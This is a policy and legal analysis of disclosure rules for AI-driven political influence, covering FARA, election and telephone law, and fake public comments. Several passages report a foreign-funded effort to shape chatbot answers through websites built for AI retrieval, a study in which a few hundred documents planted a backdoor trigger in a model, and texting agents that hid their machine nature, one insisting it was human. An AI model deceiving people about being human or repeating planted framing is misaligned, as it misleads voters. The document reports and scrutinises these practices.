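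Opponents of new rules see the exemption as protecting speech. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* reported that Sean Cooksey, then a commissioner, called the FEC's decision "a win for free speech on the internet". A disclaimer requirement would affect people with small audiences as well as professionals, and an amateur who accepts $50 from a local campaign may not know that federal law applies. Campaign Legal Center suggests a minimum payment threshold for this reason. The older argument that campaign reports already inform the public is weaker, because voters can't tell which video a payment to an agency funded.

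In *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, Weber (2026) proposes that the FEC adopt the FTC's test, which would require disclosure of any material connection to a campaign, including gifts and special access. He cites the Dilley Meme Team, which made AI-generated posts supporting Donald Trump in 2024 and received gifts and press credentials from the campaign. A rule limited to cash would not have covered these benefits. But favours are common in politics, and the FEC would have to decide whether a volunteer who gets a good seat at a rally must disclose it in every post.

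The petition's wording would also cover posts that it may not have been meant to cover. The non-profit in the invented case paid an AI company $6,000 to write its posts. On a literal reading, the agent created those posts "for a fee", so each of the 1,140 attacks on the House candidate would need a disclaimer. So would a citizen's post urging a vote against a candidate, if the citizen wrote it with a paid chatbot subscription. The petition is aimed at influencers, so the FEC could limit the wording to payments for access to someone else's audience. The non-profit's posts would then again need no disclaimers, because its agent reaches other people's followers for free by replying to those people.

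### California and Texas

California is one of two states that require paid political influencers to disclose the payment, according to the Associated Press (2026). Its older disclaimer requirements covered online advertisements only when the campaign committee posted them itself, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 678* (2023) extended the requirement to anyone a committee pays to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure online.

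The law took effect in 2024, and its enforcement is weak. California's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, can ask a court to order an influencer to disclose a payment, but Fortune (2026) reports that this can take months, and the election may be over by then.

One of the first tests was a complaint about Tom Steyer's 2026 campaign for governor, which had spent more than $123,000 on influencers. Net Influencer's *California Gubernatorial Candidate Tom Steyer Faces Complaint Over Undisclosed Influencer Payments* also describes the campaign's $400,000 deal with the influencer Espina, who disclosed it publicly. The campaign said it had hired him as a strategic adviser and that his posts about the race were his own idea. That distinction would hardly matter under the FTC's Guides, because a business relationship counts as a material connection even if the company didn't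 pay for the particular post.

AB 1130, a bill by Assembly Member Marc Berman, would let the commission fine influencers and committees up to $5,000 per violation without going to court. The Senate passed it in late August 2026, according to Modern Action's *California Senate Passes Bill on Influencer Disclosure* (2026). If it became law, campaigns would have much more reason to check that the people they pay disclose the payment.

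The Texas Ethics Commission voted 7–0 in June 2024 to require influencers to disclose payments for political advertising. It acted after reports that a company run by allies of Attorney General Ken Paxton had secretly paid influencers to defend him during his impeachment. Campaign Legal Center cites the vote as a model in a petition written 16 months later, but the petition mentions no penalty under the rule.

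### Can an AI persona be an endorser?

Under the FTC's Guides, a message from an invented person can count as an endorsement. The endorser is the party whose opinion the message appears to reflect, and this party "could be or appear to be" an individual, a group or an institution. An invented neighbour appears to be an individual, so the message can meet the definition even though the neighbour isn't real.

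The duty to disclose still has to fall on a person or company. The Guides give the example of a "dog influencer" with its own account and many followers. If a manufacturer sends the owner free dog food and asks them to feature it on the dog's account, the resulting posts are endorsements, and the owner has a connection to disclose. The owner of a popular AI character who accepts money from a brand is in the same position.

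An advertiser that runs the character itself has no separate endorser to instruct, so it alone is responsible for the disclosure. The table applies the same reasoning to politics. None of the political rules mentions AI personas, so the table's answers are the most likely readings of those rules.

| Who runs the persona | Recommending a product | Attacking a candidate for Congress in free posts | Supporting a California ballot measure |
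|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor itself | The sponsor must disclose | Nobody has to | The sponsor, if it is a campaign committee, under the older disclaimer rules |
| An agency that the sponsor pays | Both must disclose | Nobody has to | Probably the agency, as the person whom the committee paid to post |
| An owner with an existing audience, whom the sponsor pays | Both must disclose | Nobody has to | The owner |

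In the invented case, the non-profit runs the personas itself. Senate Bill 678 doesn't fit, because nobody was paid to post, and the AI company was paid only to supply the model. The older California rules on a committee's own advertisements fit better. The 7,860 posts about the measure cost $5,240, and an organisation that spends $1,000 or more in a year on independent political messages generally counts as a committee in California. If the non-profit counts as one, the most natural reading is that the agent is its publishing tool and the 40 neighbours' posts are its own advertisements.

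## Agents that speak for foreign governments

While American rules on campaign messages and paid endorsements depend mostly on money and what it bought, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) depends on who directs the speaker. Anyone in the United States who does political or publicity work at the request of a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice, label the material they send out and file copies of it. Congress passed the Act in 1938 to expose people who were spreading propaganda for Nazi Germany and other foreign powers. Registered agents can argue for any position, as long as the public can find out on whose behalf they are speaking.

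### Who counts as a foreign agent

As in election law, an "agent" under the Act is a person who acts for someone else. Its definition of "person" covers individuals, companies, associations and other groups of people, but not software. If a foreign ministry asks an American company to run an AI agent, the company is the foreign agent and the AI agent is its tool.

A person becomes a foreign agent if all of the following are true:

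- The person acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, which can be a private company as well as a government, or under its direction or control. Acting for an intermediary that the principal largely controls or finances also counts.
- The work is political activity, publicity or public relations, raising or spending money, or dealing with US officials on the principal's behalf.
- The work takes place within the United States.

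A person can be a foreign agent without being paid. Acting at a foreign government's "request" can be enough, and a federal appeals court held in 1982 that a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea. A volunteer who does what the government asks can therefore be a foreign agent, but someone who merely shares its opinions is not.

The Justice Department's registration form defines political activity as anything a person does believing or intending that it will influence any section of the American public on US policy, or on the interests and policies of a foreign government. Posts, websites and text messages can all qualify, whether or not they are true and whether a person or a model wrote them.

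FARA covers only work done in the United States, so it excludes many covert networks. The Regulatory Review describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, about a system of AI-generated personas that had targeted 117 members of Congress. Employees who run such a system from Beijing have no duty to register, although an American they hired to help might.

### What a registered agent has to do

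A foreign agent's main duties are to:

1. Register within ten days of becoming an agent, and before doing any work for the principal.
2. File the contract, or a written account of an oral agreement, and any later changes to it.
3. Have the employees who work directly for the principal file short forms of their own.
4. Put a "conspicuous statement" in all informational materials that names the agent and the principal, and tells readers that the Justice Department has more information.
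5. File copies of those materials within 48 hours of first sending them out.
6. Report every six months on the money received and spent, and on the work done.

Anyone can read the filings online.

The exemptions cover diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, and people doing purely religious, academic, scientific or artistic work. They also cover many people who lobby for private foreign clients and have registered under the ordinary lobbying law. Companies rely most on the exemption for commercial work. The department's regulations extend it to political work that directly furthers a foreign company's business, as long as no foreign government or party directs the work and the work does not directly promote their interests.

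A wilful violation of the Foreign Agents Registration Act carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The maximum for a missing label alone is six months and $5,000. The attorney general can also ask a court to order someone to comply. But when the Justice Department sued the casino developer Steve Wynn to make him register over alleged lobbying for China, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that nobody can be forced to register after the relationship with the foreign principal has ended. A covert campaign that lasts a month would probably be over before the department could sue.

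### Section 951

Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a separate offence for an individual to agree to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice as long as under FARA.

Section 951 covers any kind of work, so prosecutors can use it against someone who follows a dissident as well as someone who spreads propaganda. But the agent must act for a foreign government, not a foreign company or party, and a mere request from that government is not enough. The definition also excludes people engaged in legal commercial transactions. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant knew about the duty to notify, whereas under FARA they have to prove that the defendant wilfully broke the law. Registering under FARA also counts as notice under section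 951 for the individuals listed in the registration.

### Clock Tower X's contract with Israel

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign, owns Clock Tower X, a company in Ohio. Its work for Israel is an unusually well-documented attempt by a government to influence what chatbots tell people. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), an unsigned article that discloses that Claude helped draft it, gives the dates from the filings. Clock Tower X signed the contract on 8 September 2025 with Havas Media Germany, an advertising company working for the Israeli government, and registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) ten days later. FARA covers intermediaries, so Israel's name appears in the filings even though the contract was with a German company.

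Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, reported the terms that September. The first contract, worth $6 million, required at least 50 million views a month, with at least 80% of the content suited to Generation Z. Clock Tower X also agreed to produce "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT, and the phrase apparently means getting chatbots to describe Israel more favourably.

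The price then rose quickly. A work order that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, for April to October 2026. They total $31.5 million, about two-thirds of the $46.5 million reported for the whole contract. The filing gives far less detail about the work. Each payment is for "digital advertising", and in the field for a full description of its activities, the company wrote "Activities consistent with the registration".

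By early 2026 Clock Tower X had set up at least 11 websites, each with its own name and apparent purpose, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. Cognitura describes itself as a research and education platform on radicalisation, Fact Signal checks facts, and Allyvia argues for the US–Israeli alliance. All the sites carry the FARA label, which names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel.

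The contractors designed the sites for AI systems. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reports that Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages the platform picked up. It favoured pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that a publisher can make its information easier to retrieve.

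The Department of Justice index lists 38 sets of informational materials that Clock Tower X filed between 29 May and 2 August 2026. The 29 May submission includes an email dated 22 April (Clock Tower X, 2026). Unless the company had already filed that email, it missed the 48-hour deadline by about five weeks.

Israel has also paid other firms for automated or AI-written publicity. Responsible Statecraft, citing the news site Sludge, reports that Havas gave the public relations firm SKDKnickerbocker a $600,000 contract to operate bots that spread pro-Israel messages on social media. SKDKnickerbocker ended its registration for Israel in August 2025. A year later, 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* described the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which the American advertising company Piro runs with Israeli money. The institute published more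 than 100 articles in its first month, and AI wrote many of them.

### Text conversations with "John"

In November 2025, Americans began receiving texts from people with ordinary first names who said they belonged to "Partners in Peace" or, later, "Friends for Peace". Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* documented dozens of these messages. A woman in Alabama texted with "John" for three days in January. He asked for her views on Israel, told her that much of the content about Gaza on X was fake, and sent a video from a YouTube channel that Clock Tower X created. The magazine could not find an organisation of either name that matched the messages.

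Payments connect the texts to the contract. According to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, a filing from spring 2026 shows that Parscale's firm paid $6 million of the Israeli funds to SparkFire Technologies. SparkFire uses AI to send people personalised messages, then analyses their answers to target the next message. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Ynetnews, put the payments at $6.5 million by mid-May and the number of texts in the millions. SparkFire also works for domestic clients, including the American political committee Jefferson Rising (2026), which reported paying it $110,335 in July.

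SparkFire advertises a 45% conversion rate, but it is unclear what it counts as a conversion, and it has an obvious interest in a high figure. It is also unclear how much of each conversation a person writes. A SparkFire spokesperson said that human team members are involved throughout and interact directly with recipients. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, thought the sender was either a simple chatbot or a person choosing from prepared replies. In June, the artist Beth Surdut told her correspondent that he did not seem to be a real person, and he tried to convince her that he was.

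Most of the texts did not name Israel, but in one conversation the sender acknowledged that Clock Tower X was supporting the campaign on behalf of the State of Israel. A FARA lawyer told Responsible Statecraft that if Clock Tower X was behind the messages, the label should have been in the texts themselves. The lawyer thought the Justice Department would most likely respond with a letter asking the company to comply.

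Clock Tower X might argue that a reply written for one person is not "informational material". The Act supports this argument for the duty to file copies, which covers only material suitable for circulation to two or more people. The duty to label has no such limit. The argument is also weak on the facts, because the opening messages and the videos went to many people.

The label that Clock Tower X uses on its websites has 165 characters, too many for a single standard text, which holds 160. The company could have shortened the first message to "paid for by the State of Israel" and sent the full label next, but recipients who knew that Israel was paying would probably have been less willing to chat with John.

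### Do chatbots cite the sites and repeat the label?

Reporters who tried to find out whether chatbots use the sites got different results.

| Who tested, and when | What they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, early 2026 | Prompts meant to make chatbots cite the sites | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited none of them |
| Axios, April 2026 | A question about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites | ChatGPT cited none of them |
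| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the US | Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | The latest news from Paxpoint, one of the sites | Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot left out the Israeli connection; Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned it |

Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train "AI" Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* also found that Copilot cited Parscale's websites. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Drop Site tested different chatbots several months later, when the sites had published more. Answers also vary from day to day. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on another company's search infrastructure, so its results can change at any time. Some AI search tools probably do cite the sites, but a few prompts can't show how often.

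There is even less evidence that the sites change what chatbots say when the chatbots don't cite a source. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites' information, but declined to publish data. Drop Site points to an Anthropic study from October 2025 in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model. Those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is quite different from getting a model to adopt a government's view of a war when it has been trained on millions of other documents about that war.

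Clock Tower X labels its websites, but the label can disappear when an AI system summarises them. FARA does not require a chatbot to repeat the label, because the duty falls on the foreign agent, and Perplexity was not working at Israel's request when it cited Allyvia. The Intercept points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, click through to the site and scroll to the bottom to find out who paid. The May copy of a Cognitura article also has the label near the title, but the user would still have to open the page. Drop Site reports that most of the sites have only a few hundred visitors a month.

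### Parscale's defence

In July 2026, Vice President JD Vance told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a discreet, well-funded campaign was trying to derail US peace talks with Iran, and cited a Time magazine article about Parscale's contract. Parscale denied working against the talks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*, he said, "Everything I created and did is publicly disclosed through the FARA process."

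He is largely right about the websites and the money. Journalists know about the chatbot clause, the payments and SparkFire's role because Clock Tower X filed documents about them. His argument is much weaker for the texts. SparkFire's role became public in a filing about six months after the first messages arrived. Someone who receives a text from "Friends for Peace" also has no reason to search a Justice Department database for "Clock Tower X". When asked whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, Parscale replied, "What do you define as a real organization?" The name appears above the FARA label in a footer on the Fact Signal site, but most recipients would never see it.

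### The Russian bot farm of 2024

FARA gives the public this information only if a foreign agent registers. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted an unregistered Russian network on X. Its personas, including "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", appeared to be ordinary Americans with pro-Russian opinions. The department said that an employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had led the development of the software, which used AI to create the accounts. It also said that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had set up an organisation to run the network with the Kremlin's approval. The department seized two internet domains and obtained warrants to search 968 accounts, which X suspended.

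The operators had used the two American domains to create email addresses for registering the fake accounts. The Justice Department alleged that the FSB's use of these domains violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, and that the payments for them violated money laundering law. The department did not rely on FARA or section 951, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any post was false or that any account should have carried a label.

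That approach depends on a link to sanctions or to American infrastructure. If the FSB had registered the accounts with email addresses from a Russian company, the department would have had no domains to seize. The sanctions argument would also help little against a friendly government. Israel, for example, is not under US sanctions, so if Clock Tower X had never registered, prosecutors would have had to rely mainly on FARA or section 951.

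### Enforcement since 2025

On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct similar to traditional espionage by foreign governments. She told the unit that administers FARA to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and she disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The new charging policy helps explain why the FARA lawyer expected a missing label on a political text message to lead to a letter and not a prosecution.

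Criminal cases did not stop entirely. In October 2025 Yaoning Sun, who had managed a local election campaign in California, pleaded guilty under section 951 to acting for China without notifying the attorney general. According to FARA.us, a legal information site, a jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman from Florida, of FARA violations in 2026. Prosecutors had charged Rivera in 2022 over a $50 million consulting contract with an American subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. His case, which was about secret lobbying, predated the directive, so it is weak evidence of which new cases the department would bring.

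The Justice Department has been revising its FARA regulations since December 2021. The current regulations mainly describe how to label printed matter, broadcasts and films, so registrants must work out where the label belongs on a social media reply or in a chat. The department proposed new rules in January 2025. According to the law firm Covington, an official notice from August 2026 says that the department is considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of those proposals. The final rule would clarify how to label digital media and expand the exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use. The notice came within a week of Todd Blanche taking office as attorney general and gave no publication date. The department does not appear to have published the rule since.

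A clearer rule could specify whether every text in a conversation needs a label or only the first. But it could not require a chatbot company to keep the label unless the company was itself working for the foreign government.

### The United Kingdom's scheme

The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme started on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. Under its political influence tier, anyone whom a foreign power directs to carry out or arrange political influence activities in the UK must register the arrangement within 28 days. Under its enhanced tier, which applied to Russia and Iran from the start, people must register almost any activity that those states direct in the UK, within ten days and before it begins. Failing to register carries a maximum prison sentence of two years under the political influence tier and five under the enhanced tier.

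The British scheme covers foreign governments, their agencies and ruling parties, but not ordinary foreign companies. Someone who publishes a message at a foreign government's direction does not have to register it under the political tier if the message makes that direction reasonably clear. If Clock Tower X had run its text campaign in Britain and named Israel in every message, the messages alone would not have required registration. Under FARA, it must both register and label its messages.

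A British recipient could still be worse informed than an American one, because the British scheme does not require a label on each message once the arrangement is publicly registered, even under the enhanced tier. An agency could register and then send texts from "John" without naming the government behind them.

### The invented case with a foreign backer

Suppose a foreign company had directed the Californian non-profit to run its campaign. The non-profit would be doing publicity work in the United States at a foreign principal's request, so it would be a foreign agent unless an exemption applied. Its federal duties would depend mainly on whether a government was involved.

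| Who directs the campaign | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company that wants to sell buses for the new line | Probably exempt as commercial work | Does not apply |
| A foreign company acting on its government's instructions | Registration, filing and labels | Could apply to employees who knew the government was in control |
| A foreign government | Registration, filing and labels | Applies, but registering under FARA counts as notice |

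In the bus company's case, readers might have learned nothing about the foreign backer from FARA. The exemption would be harder to claim if the company had no business interest in the ballot measure.

If no exemption applied, the non-profit would have to register before the first post and include the label in all 9,000 replies. A free account on X allows 280 characters per post. A label as long as Clock Tower X's would use 165, leaving 115 for the argument about the bus line. The non-profit would also have to file copies of the posts within 48 hours of sending them. This is easy to automate, but someone would have to know what the agent had published.

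FARA's duty to label may not cover the 1,140 attacks on the House candidate. The duty applies to material sent "for or in the interests of" the foreign principal, and the foreign company asked only for support for the ballot measure, so the non-profit could argue that the attacks were outside the arrangement. That argument would be risky if the candidate opposed the bus line, since the attacks would then have served the company's interests.

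Labelling the posts would not make the campaign legal. California prohibits foreign principals from spending money on state or local ballot measures, directly or through anyone else, and can fine them the amount they spent. If the foreign company supplied the $6,000, the $5,240 that paid for the 7,860 posts on the measure would break that rule. Federal law also bans foreign spending in elections to Congress, so the remaining $760 could get both organisations into legal trouble, even though neither had decided to oppose the candidate.

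## Calls, texts and public comments made by machines

The foreign agent label has to appear on political material however the agent sends it, but most other American rules on automated messages depend on the channel. Federal law sets strict rules for automated calls to voters and very few for automated texts. California had no law written for machines that send comments to public officials until 2026.

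### Artificial voices on the telephone

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls to mobile phones in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has agreed to them or there is an emergency. The ban applies whatever the purpose of the call, so it covers campaigns as well as sellers. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Act. An agent that talks to voters on their mobile phones in a synthetic voice therefore needs their consent, even if everything it tells them is true.

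The rules for home landlines are looser. A campaign may make three such calls to a landline in any 30 days without consent, as long as it offers a way to stop them.

Every artificial-voice call must begin by identifying the person or organisation responsible for it, and must give a telephone number. The rules do not require callers to disclose that the voice is artificial. In August 2024 the FCC proposed making callers disclose their use of AI, with a definition broad enough to cover AI-written texts. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

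People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. They do not have to prove that they lost money, a requirement that stops most voters from suing over a political bot in California.

### Why texts mostly escape these rules

The FCC treats a text as a call, but a campaign's AI texting agent can still avoid the Act's consent requirements. The Act restricts texts from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns take numbers from voter lists, so their equipment usually doesn't qualify. The Act also restricts artificial voices, but in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) a federal appeals court held that a text doesn't use a voice because it makes no sound.

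The national Do Not Call list doesn't help either, because it covers sales calls and not political ones.

Telephone companies themselves require organisations to register before sending bulk texts from ordinary numbers, and a non-profit called Campaign Verify checks that political senders are who they claim to be. The companies may therefore know who is behind a message when the recipient doesn't, as with the texts that SparkFire's "John" sent on Israel's behalf.

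### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. The caller ID showed the number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

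Investigators could trace the calls because each telephone company keeps a record of which company passed it each call. An industry group followed those records back to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put the calls on the network, and Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company that makes automated calls. State officials named both companies on February 6, about two weeks after the primary.

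In late February, Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that a political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording used in the calls. Carpenter had used software from ElevenLabs and said it took less than 20 minutes. Kramer then admitted he was responsible. He had done paid work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but said the calls were his own idea and that he wanted to warn people about AI. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

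This is probably the fullest public test of attribution for an AI-generated political message. Kramer had left a carrier's records, a payment and a witness, and he confessed. Even so, the legal results were mixed:

| Proceeding | Defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, August 2024 | Lingo Telecom | Agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully |
| FCC, September 2024 | Kramer | $6 million fine |
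| New Hampshire criminal trial, June 2025 | Kramer | Acquitted of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate |
| Federal civil suit by the League of Women Voters and individual voters | Kramer | Ordered in late 2025 to pay $22,500 to three voters |

The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, not for the voice. Federal law prohibits displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm, so a human impressionist displaying Sullivan's number would have broken the same rule. Lingo's case also concerned the number. Carriers rate each call by how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed, and Lingo gave some of these calls the highest rating without checking.

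At his trial, Kramer argued that the primary was only a straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had refused to recognise it, and Biden's name was not on the ballot. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so it is unclear whether that argument persuaded them or they believed Kramer meant the calls as a warning. The acquittal doesn't cancel the federal fine, which rests on a different law and a lower standard of proof.

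Kramer told the Associated Press that he would pay neither the fine nor the civil judgment. To collect a fine, the FCC must ask the Justice Department to sue, and there is no public sign that the department has done so. Lingo's $1 million was the only substantial sum that anyone agreed to pay.

Carriers remain the weak point in this system. The FCC requires them to describe in its Robocall Mitigation Database what they do to stop illegal calls. In November 2026 a bipartisan coalition of 48 attorneys general urged the commission to improve the database, according to the California Department of Justice's *The Battle Continues* (2026).

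### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The texts that AI agents sent for campaigns in 2026 mostly identified the candidate but less consistently disclosed that a machine was writing. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the agents as language models that campaigns load with approved material and instruct in how to engage voters. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the technology because he wanted to hear from more people than his staff could reach.

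The vendors' figures suggest that the practice was growing but far from universal. Convos, which worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, told NPR in July that it was about halfway to its 2026 target of 100. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political committee, hired Convos for Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, according to Deseret News (2026).

Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5–10% of people reply, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If each message had gone to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, so the company probably counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

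Whether a person sends the first text matters for the dialling rules and for disclosure. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends it in almost all cases, and that the AI takes over when the voter replies. The voter then has even less reason to suspect a machine than if the AI had sent the first text. But Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos' agent sends the opening texts.

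Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text but reportedly does not require it. Its co-founder Andrew Missey said some people talk longer when they know, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks campaigns should disclose the AI immediately, and considers using generative AI this way unethical even with a disclaimer. He sells a competing service that relies on human volunteers. No one appears to have counted how many campaigns disclosed their agents, and Vector's Marty Santalucia told NPR that clients are reluctant to discuss the tool publicly.

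NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose a virtual assistant in their first message. California's 2018 bot law is narrower, applying only when there is an intent to deceive and covering communication on public-facing websites and applications. A court could decide that an ordinary text message falls outside the law because it is not sent through either. A cautious campaign would disclose anyway, since a sentence such as "I'm an AI assistant for Ace Parsi" is easy to add.

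### New York's inquiry into fake comments on net neutrality

Public agencies often invite comments before they change a rule. In 2017 the FCC received 22 million of them on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026) summarises where they came from:

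- Contractors hired by the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million.
- A 19-year-old college student in California used software to invent the names and addresses on more than 7.7 million.
- An unknown party filed another 1.6 million under invented identities.

The contractors worked for companies that wanted the repeal, while the student's comments opposed it. Counting the comments would have shown very little about public opinion on either side.

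The industry spent $4.2 million on its comments. Its organisers hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, to find real supporters with offers such as gift cards. Many of the lead generators used real people's names and invented their consent. In 2021 three of them, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. Another three, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, settled in 2023 for $615,000, part of which went to authorities in California and Colorado.

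The broadband companies paid no penalty. Investigators found no direct evidence that the companies knew of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored clear warning signs. Using subcontractors can therefore protect a sponsor from liability where the law requires proof that it knew of the fraud.

Very little of this fraud depended on AI. Much of it consisted of attaching stolen names to prepared text, though the Assembly committee cites research that attributed more than a million of the comments to software that generated varied sentences. About four million of the 22 million comments were genuine, so Gail Pellerin, the Assembly member who wrote California's AB 1736, was wrong to say that bots had sent them all.

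*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, a study written before ChatGPT existed, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for federal rulemaking. It found no ruling that they violated federal law and no evidence of widespread harm. One reason for this conclusion is that a federal agency has to answer the arguments in comments but need not count them. A local board of elected officials is more likely to care how many people object.

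### The comments against Southern California's air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have encouraged a move from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. A typical item on its agenda attracts fewer than ten comments.

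A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

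The link to CiviClick was easy to find because Klink had boasted about it in a sponsored article. Whether the people named on the emails agreed to send them is still in dispute.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several of the emails came from the same CiviClick address under different names. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The shared address is weak evidence that the comments were fake, since a platform that sends emails for willing supporters might also use its own address. The email to Nastri suggests that nobody checked it carefully, but a real person could still have sent it.

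District staff contacted 172 of the people named. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The district called the result inconclusive. A Sierra Club campaigner then reached four more people on the list, who also denied writing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article.

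CiviClick denies sending emails without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also told Takemura that it had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. He had earlier described contacting more than half a million people in the region. If that is right, 20,000 emails would mean that about 4% of them agreed to send one. That rate is ordinary for this kind of outreach, so the number of emails alone doesn't prove fraud.

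### What five replies can show

If the five people were a random sample of everyone named, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of disowned comments would run from about 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 comments.

Even that range is too optimistic, because the five chose to answer. People whose names were misused may be angry enough to reply, or they may delete an unexpected email about a rule they have never heard of. Without assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, the number of disowned comments in the sample could be from 3 to 170. The four denials collected by the Sierra Club add a little evidence, but the group had supported the rules, and it's unclear how many people its campaigner tried to reach.

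The three denials show that something went wrong with at least some of the emails, unless all three people had forgotten. That is possible, because CiviClick's platform asks people questions and then drafts a letter for them, and someone who clicked through quickly may not recognise the result. But the replies cannot show whether AI wrote the emails, since a person can forge a letter by hand and a willing supporter can send one written by a model.

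A larger survey would have helped only partly. To estimate the share of fake comments to within ten percentage points, the district would have needed about 96 replies. At the response rate it got, that would have meant contacting about 3,300 people, and the replies would still have come from a self-selected group. CiviClick's records of who approved which email, if it kept them, would be much better evidence. Unlike New York's investigators, who could demand such records, the air district could only email people and hope for answers.

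It is even harder to tell whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over the rules, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against them. Two board members would have had to change their minds to reverse the result.

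### What prosecutors and legislators did

In February 2026 environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local officials wrote to Bonta and four district attorneys, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Their letter also covered emails that a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, had sent to the Bay Area's air regulators through a platform called Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle had found ten people whose names were used in that campaign without their consent. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since.

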